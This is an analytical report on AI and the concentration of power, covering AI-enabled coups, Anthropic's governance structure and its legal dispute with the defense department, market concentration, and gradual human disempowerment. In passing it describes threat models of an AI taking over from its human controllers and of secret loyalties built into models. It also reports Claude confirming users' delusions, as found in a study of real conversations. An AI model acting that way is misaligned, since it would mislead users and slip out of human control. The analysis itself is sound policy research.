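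Another objection is that effort spent on human plotters is misplaced because AI itself may be the greater danger. One reply, from a comment under *AI-enabled coups*, is that people who used AI to take power would have to trust it and would have few humans available to control it, so an AI with its own goals could easily take over from them. On this view, preventing human coups also protects against an AI takeover.

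The hardest objection to answer is that a power grab can be legal. An AI that refuses illegal orders would be useful against generals who storm a parliament. But many elected leaders have gained lasting power through steps that were legal, at least on paper, such as appointing loyal judges and changing election rules, and an AI that strictly followed the law would help with each step. Designers could tell it to protect specific things, such as regular elections and obedience to courts, but they would then be deciding which political changes to resist.

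### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

A company's own structure could stop an executive from misusing its models. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic described an unusual structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public. Its latest valuation was $965 billion, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026), so the structure would determine who controls one of the world's most valuable companies.

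Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes two main sources of control over Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost every other matter, a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The seven co-founders hold this share through a company they own, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined.

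Founders of other technology companies usually keep control through shares with extra votes. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) cites SpaceX, where Elon Musk has about 42 percent of the rights to the company's cash but more than 80 percent of the votes. If all of Musk's shares had ten votes and everyone else's had one, he would have 88 percent of the votes. His actual percentage is lower because other insiders also hold ten-vote shares. An owner who sells ten-vote shares usually gives up votes.

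Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity and can do so without losing the founders' joint vote. If they owned 10 percent of the company together, the gifts would leave them with 2 percent of the company but still 50.1 percent of the vote. They would have less to gain from putting profit before safety, but also less to lose from bad decisions. Their control ends only when the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

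| Possible problem | What the structure does about it | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Investors demand faster profits | The founders can outvote them, and the trust chooses most directors | Competitors still put pressure on the company |
| The chief executive misuses a model | Directors chosen by the trust can dismiss the chief executive | They have to find out in time |
| The founders agree on a dangerous plan | The trust can choose directors who oppose it | The founders may be able to change the trust's powers |
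| Someone builds in a secret loyalty | Nothing directly | Detection depends on security and audits |
| A government demands harmful uses | The company can afford to refuse a profitable contract | The government may punish it |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. If so, its main use is to limit investors, who are not the people best placed to misuse a secret model. The trust would become more important after most of the founders had left. Lawyers who helped design it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful, so it is odd that the strongest outside check would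 come only after most of them had left.

Formal powers may also fail when someone tries to use them. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard on "mission guardians", people who can overrule a company's investors for the sake of its mission. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have tried this: the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The attempts at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI went badly. Three cases are too few to prove that such arrangements fail, but they give no reason to rely on such an arrangement alone.

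### The dispute over military and surveillance uses

Anthropic's other conflict of 2026 was over whether a company may limit how a government uses its model. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defense department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

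Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He also argued that a promise to act lawfully would give too little protection, because AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use emergency powers to force it to provide its model, Claude. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, even though the second implied that the military needed it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and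 Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The supply chain risk designation became formal in early March.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results.

| | Lin's court in San Francisco, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
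| Retaliation for criticism | Yes, in breach of the right to free speech | No |
| Danger to military systems | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model | Reasonable to fear that a restricted model might fail during an operation |

Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Together, the rulings let the defense department keep Claude out of its own systems but stop the government from cutting Anthropic off from everyone who works with it. The department never had to keep buying from Anthropic, and MeriTalk reports that by June the department had completed about two thirds of its move to other suppliers.

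On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic warns that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

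The government's side has a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders, so a company that could decide which wars its software supports would have a kind of power that democracies normally reserve for elected leaders.

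This argument justifies buying from another supplier, but not punishing the company across the whole economy, and that punishment made the case important for concentrated power. Davidson and colleagues argue that people who can refuse are one of the main obstacles to a coup, and a supplier that refuses to help with mass surveillance plays a similar role to the reluctant Korean soldiers. A supplier is less likely to refuse if doing so could cost it billions of dollars.

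The department's lawyers also raised a version of the secret loyalties concern, arguing that Anthropic could secretly change a model before delivery to reflect the company's moral views. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models of its kind. If hidden changes are a danger, the department needs to test every supplier's models, including those of companies with which it has no dispute.

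The dispute also shows a conflict between two safeguards. Buying from several companies makes it harder for one of them to control the army through a hidden loyalty in its model, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace a company that objects. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Contract terms at one company therefore cannot prevent mass surveillance for long. A lasting limit would need a law that applies to the government whichever model it uses.

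### Concentration in chips, cloud services and models

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's market share in percent and adding the results. A market with one company scores 10,000, and one with ten equal companies scores 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The table applies this method to three markets that AI developers depend on or compete in. The market shares are common industry estimates for chips, Synergy Research Group estimates for cloud services, and Menlo Ventures estimates for models.

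| Market | Largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | Nvidia, at least 80% | At least 6,400 |
| Cloud services, third quarter of 2025 | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | About 1,400 to 1,600 |
| Models sold to businesses, late 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | About 2,800 to 2,900 |

Chips are the most concentrated market, and Nvidia itself depends on a concentrated supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines needed to make them. The estimate for models is less certain, partly because its source, Menlo Ventures, has invested in Anthropic.

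Shares in the market for models also change quickly. Menlo estimated OpenAI's share at 50 percent in 2023, and two years later it had fallen to a little over half that. This suggests that customers can switch and that the leader cannot charge whatever it likes. But the customers moved mostly to two other very rich companies. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which almost no newcomer could match.

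The markets are also linked. Amazon and Google sell computing power to Anthropic, own large stakes in it and compete with it. Merger law is poorly suited to such partnerships because nobody buys the whole company. In 2024, Britain's competition authority decided it could not investigate either company's partnership with Anthropic as a merger. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned in a January 2025 report that such partnerships could make it hard for AI developers to change cloud providers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about rivals. The report did not lead directly to a case.

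Authorities have had more success with older products. An American judge ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search, and in 2025 banned exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine and Gemini AI app. The judge did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. In late 2025, the European Commission began examining whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face special duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act. It also opened a case on whether Meta was unfairly keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp.

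These cases can keep a market open, but competition law is of limited use against concentrated power in general. In the United States, a company may lawfully have a monopoly if it won customers with a better product. Competition law also doesn't cover a model that a developer keeps for its own use, since there is no market for it. More competition can also make developers take greater risks. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic states in its filing that its business will lose to rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI.

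Competition law could prevent some safety agreements, such as the capability limits that OpenAI proposed in November. An agreement between competitors not to sell better products can be illegal, so the labs would probably need a government to approve or require the limits.

### Do open-weight models spread power?

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, then run and change it without the developer's permission. If such models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, no company can keep an important capability to itself for long. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months.

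Evidence on how much people use open-weight models is mixed. Menlo estimated that they had 11 percent of the business market in late 2025, down from 19 percent a year earlier. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, they accounted for about a third of use. Programmers who can easily compare models may choose open ones more often than large companies, which also want support and someone to hold responsible.

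Running a downloaded model still requires hardware. Kimi K2, a Chinese model released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs a terabyte of memory, or at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A newspaper or small ministry would probably rent these chips from a cloud company. But it could choose among several companies, and no developer could withdraw or secretly alter the copy it had already downloaded. This would make it more independent, even if Nvidia and the cloud companies still earned money from its use of the model.

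Open-weight models offer less protection against a coup. They shorten the time a small group has exclusive access, but a few months might be enough, especially if the group uses its best model to build a better one. They also give criminals and propagandists tools that nobody can take back. Releasing a slightly older model once defenders have had time to prepare would keep much of the benefit at lower risk.

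### The charge of regulatory capture

Some people fear that AI safety rules will concentrate power through regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. David Sacks, the technology investor and Trump adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture in October 2025 and later made the same charge against Amodei's legislative outline.

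The mechanism is plausible, because the cost of following a rule often depends little on a company's size. Compliance that costs $5 million a year takes 0.05 percent of a company's revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, but 25 percent if it is $20 million. Privacy law also provides evidence. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the EU's data protection law took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17 percent more concentrated. Google's share grew. The number of suppliers per website recovered within the year.

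The usual reply is that lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California did from the main duties in SB 53. For a developer above that law's $500 million revenue threshold, the same $5 million would be at most 1 percent of revenue. Amodei's proposal to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one would affect the leading company first and give others time to catch up. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, and large investors have paid for campaigns against state rules, which does not fit a simple story of regulatory capture. But a company can sincerely believe in a rule and still profit from it, so legislators should judge each proposal by its effects, not by who supports it.

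The objection is stronger when applied to governments. Amodei's outline includes a power to block training. A president who wanted to punish a company for its criticism could use that power to delay its next model, and cite national security as the reason. The events of February 2026 make this plausible, and Anthropic would have been an obvious target.

The danger is greatest with rules that require permission and depend on an official's judgment. A duty to publish safety plans and report incidents gives the government much less to withhold. If lawmakers want a power to stop training, they could give it to an agency whose head the president cannot easily dismiss, require it to give technical reasons in writing, and let a court review the decision within days. They could also apply the same tests to models the government builds or orders for itself, which a law aimed only at private companies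 would not cover.

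## Human agency and the argument for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, even if no one seizes power. The argument for it explains fairly well why governments and companies might need most people less, but it is weaker on why all humans, including the owners of AI, would lose influence.

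Human agency is people's ability, alone and together, to make and carry out the decisions that shape their lives. A person can lose some of it by relying too much on AI, and a society can lose some when its institutions stop responding to people. Either can happen without the other. Someone who lets a chatbot write every message to their partner still has a vote that counts as much as before. AI could also help every citizen write better complaints to a ministry, even if the ministry no longer had any reason to read them.

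### Why institutions serve people

The best-known version of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It has five main steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labor, taxes, consent and attention.
2. AI will be able to supply most of what institutions now need from people, at a lower cost.
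3. Competition punishes institutions that keep people in their roles anyway.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
5. In the end, people cannot win back the influence they have lost.

The argument for gradual disempowerment starts from the premise that "humans are extremely useful to various social systems", as Kulveit writes in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. A government that needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, whoever is in office. Elections and courts also protect people, but a government finds it harder to ignore these institutions when it depends on the people they protect. Similarly, customs that left people unable to work or raise children tended to die out with the groups that adopted them. This check on culture would weaken if machines did the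 work.

Competition pushes organizations to replace people with AI, so people could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. If one freight company has staff approve every route and its competitor lets AI do it in a second, the slower company loses customers even if its managers value human judgment. Ministries and armies face similar pressure from other countries. People who lose their wages then have less money to support newspapers or political campaigns, so politicians hear less from them and have less reason to slow automation. News and entertainment made by AI could also persuade the public that handing over more decisions is normal.

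Kulveit and colleagues call the result an existential catastrophe because they think it could be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence that people lastingly have no realistic way to reverse. By that definition, even a large and prosperous population could be permanently disempowered. A century of bad conditions would not qualify if people could have ended them.

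### A state that lives on AI profits

A hypothetical example shows how a government could stop needing its citizens. A state collects $240 billion a year from taxes on wages and workers' spending, and $60 billion from other sources. When AI takes over most work, these taxes on wages and spending fall to $60 billion, but the state now collects $300 billion a year from the profits of AI companies, half of it from the largest one.

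| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $300 billion | $420 billion |
| Share that depends on workers | 80% | 14% |
| Revenue lost in a one-month general strike | $20 billion (6.7%) | $5 billion (1.2%) |
| Revenue lost if the largest AI company leaves | None | $150 billion (36%) |
| Extra tax from $10 billion spent on schools | $15 billion | $3 billion |

The last row assumes that the schools eventually add $50 billion to wages before AI and $10 billion after it, and that the state taxes wages at 30 percent.

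This state is richer than before and can easily afford schools and pensions. But schools no longer pay for themselves, a strike hardly affects the budget, and the government has more to fear from one company than from all the country's workers. Voters can still insist on good schools, but their influence now depends almost entirely on elections, whereas before it also depended on the state's need for their work.

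States funded by oil are the closest real comparison to states funded by AI. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses them to argue that governments should start taxing AI before they lose their reason to look after citizens. The paper wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both countries give their citizens free health care and schooling but very little political power. If states funded by AI followed their example, people might live comfortably but have no say in how they were governed.

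Researchers disagree about how far oil itself weakens democracy. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries and found that dependence on oil exports was associated with less democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian.

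Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when companies found large oil fields off its coast in 1969. It now saves the state's oil income in a public fund and aims to spend only about 3 percent of the fund's value in a normal year. This suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they exist before the money arrives. But most Norwegian workers have jobs outside the oil industry and pay taxes, so Norway's government still needs them. Every oil state has also needed human soldiers, police and officials, so none of them shows what a government would do if it needed almost nobody.

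### Objections to the argument and the replies

Some critics doubt that institutions serve people well even now. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* points out that Kulveit and colleagues assume institutions are responsive enough to correct their own mistakes. If institutions are not that responsive, any remedy that relies on voters or courts is weaker than it appears. This objection does not refute the argument for gradual disempowerment, because institutions that already serve people badly can still get worse.

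Pensioners are a more difficult case for Kulveit and colleagues, because they do little paid work and yet rich democracies spend more on pensions than on almost anything else. Pensioners vote, and most workers expect to retire one day. The example of pensioners shows that votes can protect people whose labor nobody needs, at least while elections are fair, but it leaves open what would keep elections fair once the government needed hardly anyone's labor.

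In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, questions the economic step of the argument. He argues that people may stop earning wages, but humans will still own the companies, and AI can invest their money for them. If AI systems somehow earned their own income, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to people. Human owners would also decide what to buy, which would limit how far AI could push culture in directions people dislike.

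Defenders of the argument reply that owners can lose control of what they own. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king sets neither tax rates nor spending. Owners might likewise receive income from AI companies they do not understand and cannot direct. The comparison has a weakness, though, because English kings lost power through open conflict. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Owners of AI companies might also notice that they were losing control and fight back.

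Ownership is also very unequal, so Davidson's objection applies to only some people. He accepts that governments could lose interest in most citizens, leaving power with a small number of owners, executives and officials, but he disputes that those few would lose it too. He guesses that if developers learn to make AI do what people want, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. Concentrated power and the disempowerment of everyone would feel much the same to most citizens, but the distinction matters for policy. Preventing the concentration of power requires checks on owners and officials, who would be among the victims if everyone lost influence.

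Davidson also thinks that well-aligned AI, which does what its users want, would warn leaders that they were losing control and help them cooperate to prevent it. Few companies and countries lead in AI, so an agreement would not need many parties. One difficulty is deciding whose wishes a government's AI should follow. If it serves the state as an institution, a president may end up approving recommendations that no human can evaluate. If it serves the president personally, the country moves toward one-person rule. A skeptic could answer that the state's formal goals include protecting its citizens, and that AI could pursue those goals.

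Users may not want the warning, either. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment* proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which AI that satisfies shortsighted people will not make them any wiser. Davidson describes a similar scenario as an objection to his own position. In it, most people choose AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. Those who want the truth are less enthusiastic about using AI and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. He found it more convincing than he had expected.

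The disagreement is also about values. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. Handing over decisions is reasonable when people can take them back, but much riskier when they cannot, because they would then depend on the AI remaining good.

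### Could people resist in time?

A slow danger gives people time to respond. Voters could tax AI profits, share out the money and protect their political rights while they still have influence, and Davidson expects their motivation to grow as the problem becomes obvious. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and argues that gradual scenarios leave out social conflict. Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh in the related theory of accumulative risk, describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. In Jedlička's view, people would interpret events, organize and resist, as they have with earlier technologies. Fear of advanced AI could even cause an upheaval before the AI arrives, much as a rumor can start a run on a healthy bank.

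Jedlička is right that a society is unlikely to become powerless without resisting. Many winning candidates in the American elections of November 2026 had promised to limit data centers, which is a form of resistance. But people who resist need leverage, such as a strike that costs the government money, and they will have less of it if the argument for gradual disempowerment is correct.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose people's influence can range from 0 to 100 percent. Each year they lose a fixed share, *L*, of the influence they still have and win back part of what they have lost. If they always win back 10 percent of the lost influence, their influence settles at 0.1 / (*L* + 0.1). But the share they win back may fall in proportion to their remaining influence, so that people with half their influence win back only 5 percent. Their influence then settles at 1 − *L*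 / 0.1, or at zero if *L* is 10 percent or more.

| Yearly loss | Resistance stays equally effective | Resistance weakens with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 50% |
| 8% | 56% | 20% |
| 12% | 45% | 0% |

If resistance stays constant, faster automation reduces people's influence but never eliminates it. If resistance weakens as influence falls, people lose all their influence past a certain point. Nobody knows the real rates or which version is closer to the truth. But a possible threshold is still a good reason to set up taxes and legal protections early, because by the time the evidence is clear, people may have little leverage left.

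### Polycrisis as another route

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how people could lose control because a society has too many problems at once. In this model, AI will cause several kinds of harm, these will make one another much worse, and together they could cause an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that no country or company dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI pursues a single goal without limit. The model therefore does not depend on a sudden takeover by a superintelligence.

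The harms reinforce one another mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that makes a country harder to govern. Cyberattacks and accidents can use up the money and attention that officials need for other problems, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so those with the most power to act have less reason to. False information makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

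A society in this condition might let AI make most of its important decisions because any group that refused would fall behind. Bales calls the result systemic control loss. AI systems would compete on behalf of narrow interests, or pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of human well-being. People would struggle to step in because they had lost the necessary skills, could not keep up with the pace of decisions, or were profiting from the arrangement.

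Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to study, and deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help. One important omission, which Bales acknowledges, is that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms. Something like this happened in 2026, when the European Commission sent formal questions and California filed a lawsuit after the break-in at Hugging Face. Crises that come one at a time may leave a society better prepared, though several at once would be harder to handle.

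### Reliance on AI in real conversations

The best evidence on individuals comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and their coauthors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit. *Who's in Charge?* defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, since someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is just as able to reach the right place.

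One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for signs that they could disempower the user. On a test set, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
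| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, software development | Below 1% |

In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being followed or had a divine mission. In others, it wrote messages for users to send to their partners. The users sent them and then regretted it, making remarks such as "it wasn't me". These cases are rare, but at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort users' beliefs.

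Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, although the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users rated these conversations positively more often than average, but less often when they had already acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. A company that trains its model on immediate ratings could therefore reward answers that users later regret following.

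The study covers one company's product and analyzes each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether people become more dependent over months. It probably also misses many cases, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

### Experiments on skill loss

Experiments provide better evidence about skills. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned classes with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students to practice mathematics with GPT-4, with a version designed to give hints, or with neither. Students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48 percent better on practice problems than those without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. The version that gave hints improved practice results by 127 percent and largely avoided the drop in exam performance.

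*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar effect among adults. In the experiment, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, with or without AI. Those who used AI did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50 percent on a quiz afterward, compared with 67 percent for the others. Both experiments studied people learning something new.

There is less evidence that people lose skills they already have. The tumor detection study cited in the International AI Safety Report compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent after, a drop of about a fifth. But the researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

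People can also trust AI too much without losing any skill. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave business consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it.

These findings bear on two steps of the argument, though they don't show that humanity is losing influence over its institutions. If people like AI that takes decisions away from them, consumer choice will protect human influence less well than Davidson hopes. If people lose the skills to do a job, they will find it harder to take the job back, which makes a loss of influence more likely to last. Sharma and colleagues suggest another link, in which teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer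 reflected what their human members valued. Nobody has tested this yet.

### Human oversight of single decisions

The law protects human agency mainly by requiring a person to oversee important decisions. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware that they may trust it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. The organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. For uses such as hiring and credit, these rules will apply from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

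EU data protection law already limits important decisions made by a machine alone. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. This prevents a bank from avoiding the rule by having an employee simply follow the score.

Human oversight often works poorly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to do what such policies require. They may miss the system's errors or overrule it when it is right. Having a formal overseer can also make a bad system look acceptable.

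Even good oversight would not prevent gradual disempowerment. Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 caseworkers who decide a million claims a year, spending about an hour and 45 minutes on each. The agency then buys an AI system and keeps 50 of the caseworkers to oversee it, with about five minutes per claim. A regulator could object that five minutes is too short, but if the agency proved otherwise, it could comply with Article 14 despite having lost 950 people who understood the work and could have refused an unjust order.

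Article 14 is meant to reduce the risks that individual systems pose to health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't limit how many systems a government uses or how many people they replace, and it doesn't apply to most AI that writes news or runs a company. The number of decisions made under human oversight could therefore rise every year while people's overall influence fell.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, trace this gap to laws that treat AI as a product and harm as a violation of one person's rights. They would treat some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor, alongside people, the state and businesses, and design checks and balances among all four. This would draw attention to shifts in power that product law misses. It could also make it easier for a company to blame its AI, the danger that Gebru and colleagues saw in talk of "digital minds".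 Lawmakers could get much of the benefit by reserving certain roles, such as judge or military commander, for people. Reserving roles would cost money and take time, so countries in close competition would probably need to agree to do it.

### How to measure human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to estimate how disempowered people already are, but there is no accepted method. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a conceptual scale from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong human influence. A single number would not show how influence is distributed. A country would average 0.5 whether everyone had half of full influence or half the people had full influence and the rest had none.

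*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to "set and reset goals". The word "reset" is useful because a government could test whether people can still change course after they delegate a task.

| Possible measure | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of public revenue that comes from work | Whether the state still needs workers | Ordinary tax reforms also change it |
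| How often policy follows a change in public opinion | Whether voters still have influence | Governments and AI can shape opinion too |
| Share of deliberately planted errors that overseers catch | Whether oversight is more than a formality | Overseers may behave differently if they expect a test |
| How well an agency works with its AI switched off | Whether people could take the work back | The test disrupts services |

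The first two are inexpensive to track because much of the data already exists, but they would change slowly and for many possible reasons. Planted errors provide clearer evidence. If overseers at the benefits agency caught 90 of 100 wrong decisions one year and 40 the next, the agency would know that its oversight was failing even if nobody had complained. Switching off the AI is the most direct test of whether a loss of influence could become permanent. An agency could start by switching it off in one office for one day, and keep enough trained staff to pass the test.

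## What a thousand governance documents cover

Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University have classified about 1,000 laws, proposals, standards and similar documents by the risks they cover. They wanted to measure how much of AI policy addresses societal dangers, which the prominent laws and incidents described so far cannot show. The documents often cover security, reliability and privacy but rarely cover concentrated power, even though a panel of experts rated it among the most severe risks of AI.

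### A language model as coder

The documents come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. An entry can be a whole law or the part of a longer law that deals with AI. According to *Introducing AGORA*, the archive had several hundred entries when it opened in July 2024, with especially thorough coverage of US federal law from 2020 to 2023. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports more than 1,000 entries by April 2026. Most entries are still American.

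The project scores each document from 1 to 3 on each of 24 kinds of risk, using the scale from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). A document scores 1 if it never mentions the risk and 2 if it mentions the risk in a few sentences without specific measures. A score of 3, or "good coverage", requires clear measures and procedures, typically described in at least a paragraph. The document must also address the risk itself, so a bill that creates an AI regulator does not cover "governance failure" unless it explains how oversight might fail.

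Scoring 1,000 documents on 24 risks takes 24,000 judgments, so the researchers used a language model. In a pilot described in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025), they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to CSET. Six documents is a small sample for a task of this size, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, was still working on a systematic validation in 2026.

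The initiative has already found that models tend to overreport coverage of a risk when a text uses the language of governance, so high counts may be inflated. Low counts are more trustworthy, unless models also miss risks that documents describe in unusual words.

Across the whole collection, the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists these as the most and least covered risks:

| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
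|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from many AI agents interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Power centralization |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The initiative suggests that the well-covered risks fit existing legal and technical frameworks. A legislator can adapt an earlier privacy law, but has no such law to adapt for thousands of AI agents trading with one another.

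### Breadth and depth in federal documents

Hung and colleagues examined the 684 US federal documents in AGORA whose last major step, such as a proposal or a vote, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. For each risk, they measured breadth, the share of all documents that mention it, and depth, the share of those mentions that amount to good coverage. Security weaknesses in AI systems have a breadth of 48.5 percent (332 documents) and a depth of 22 percent (73 of the 332). Toxic content has less breadth but more depth, since only 38 documents (5.6 percent) mention it, but 17 of them (44.7 percent) have good coverage.

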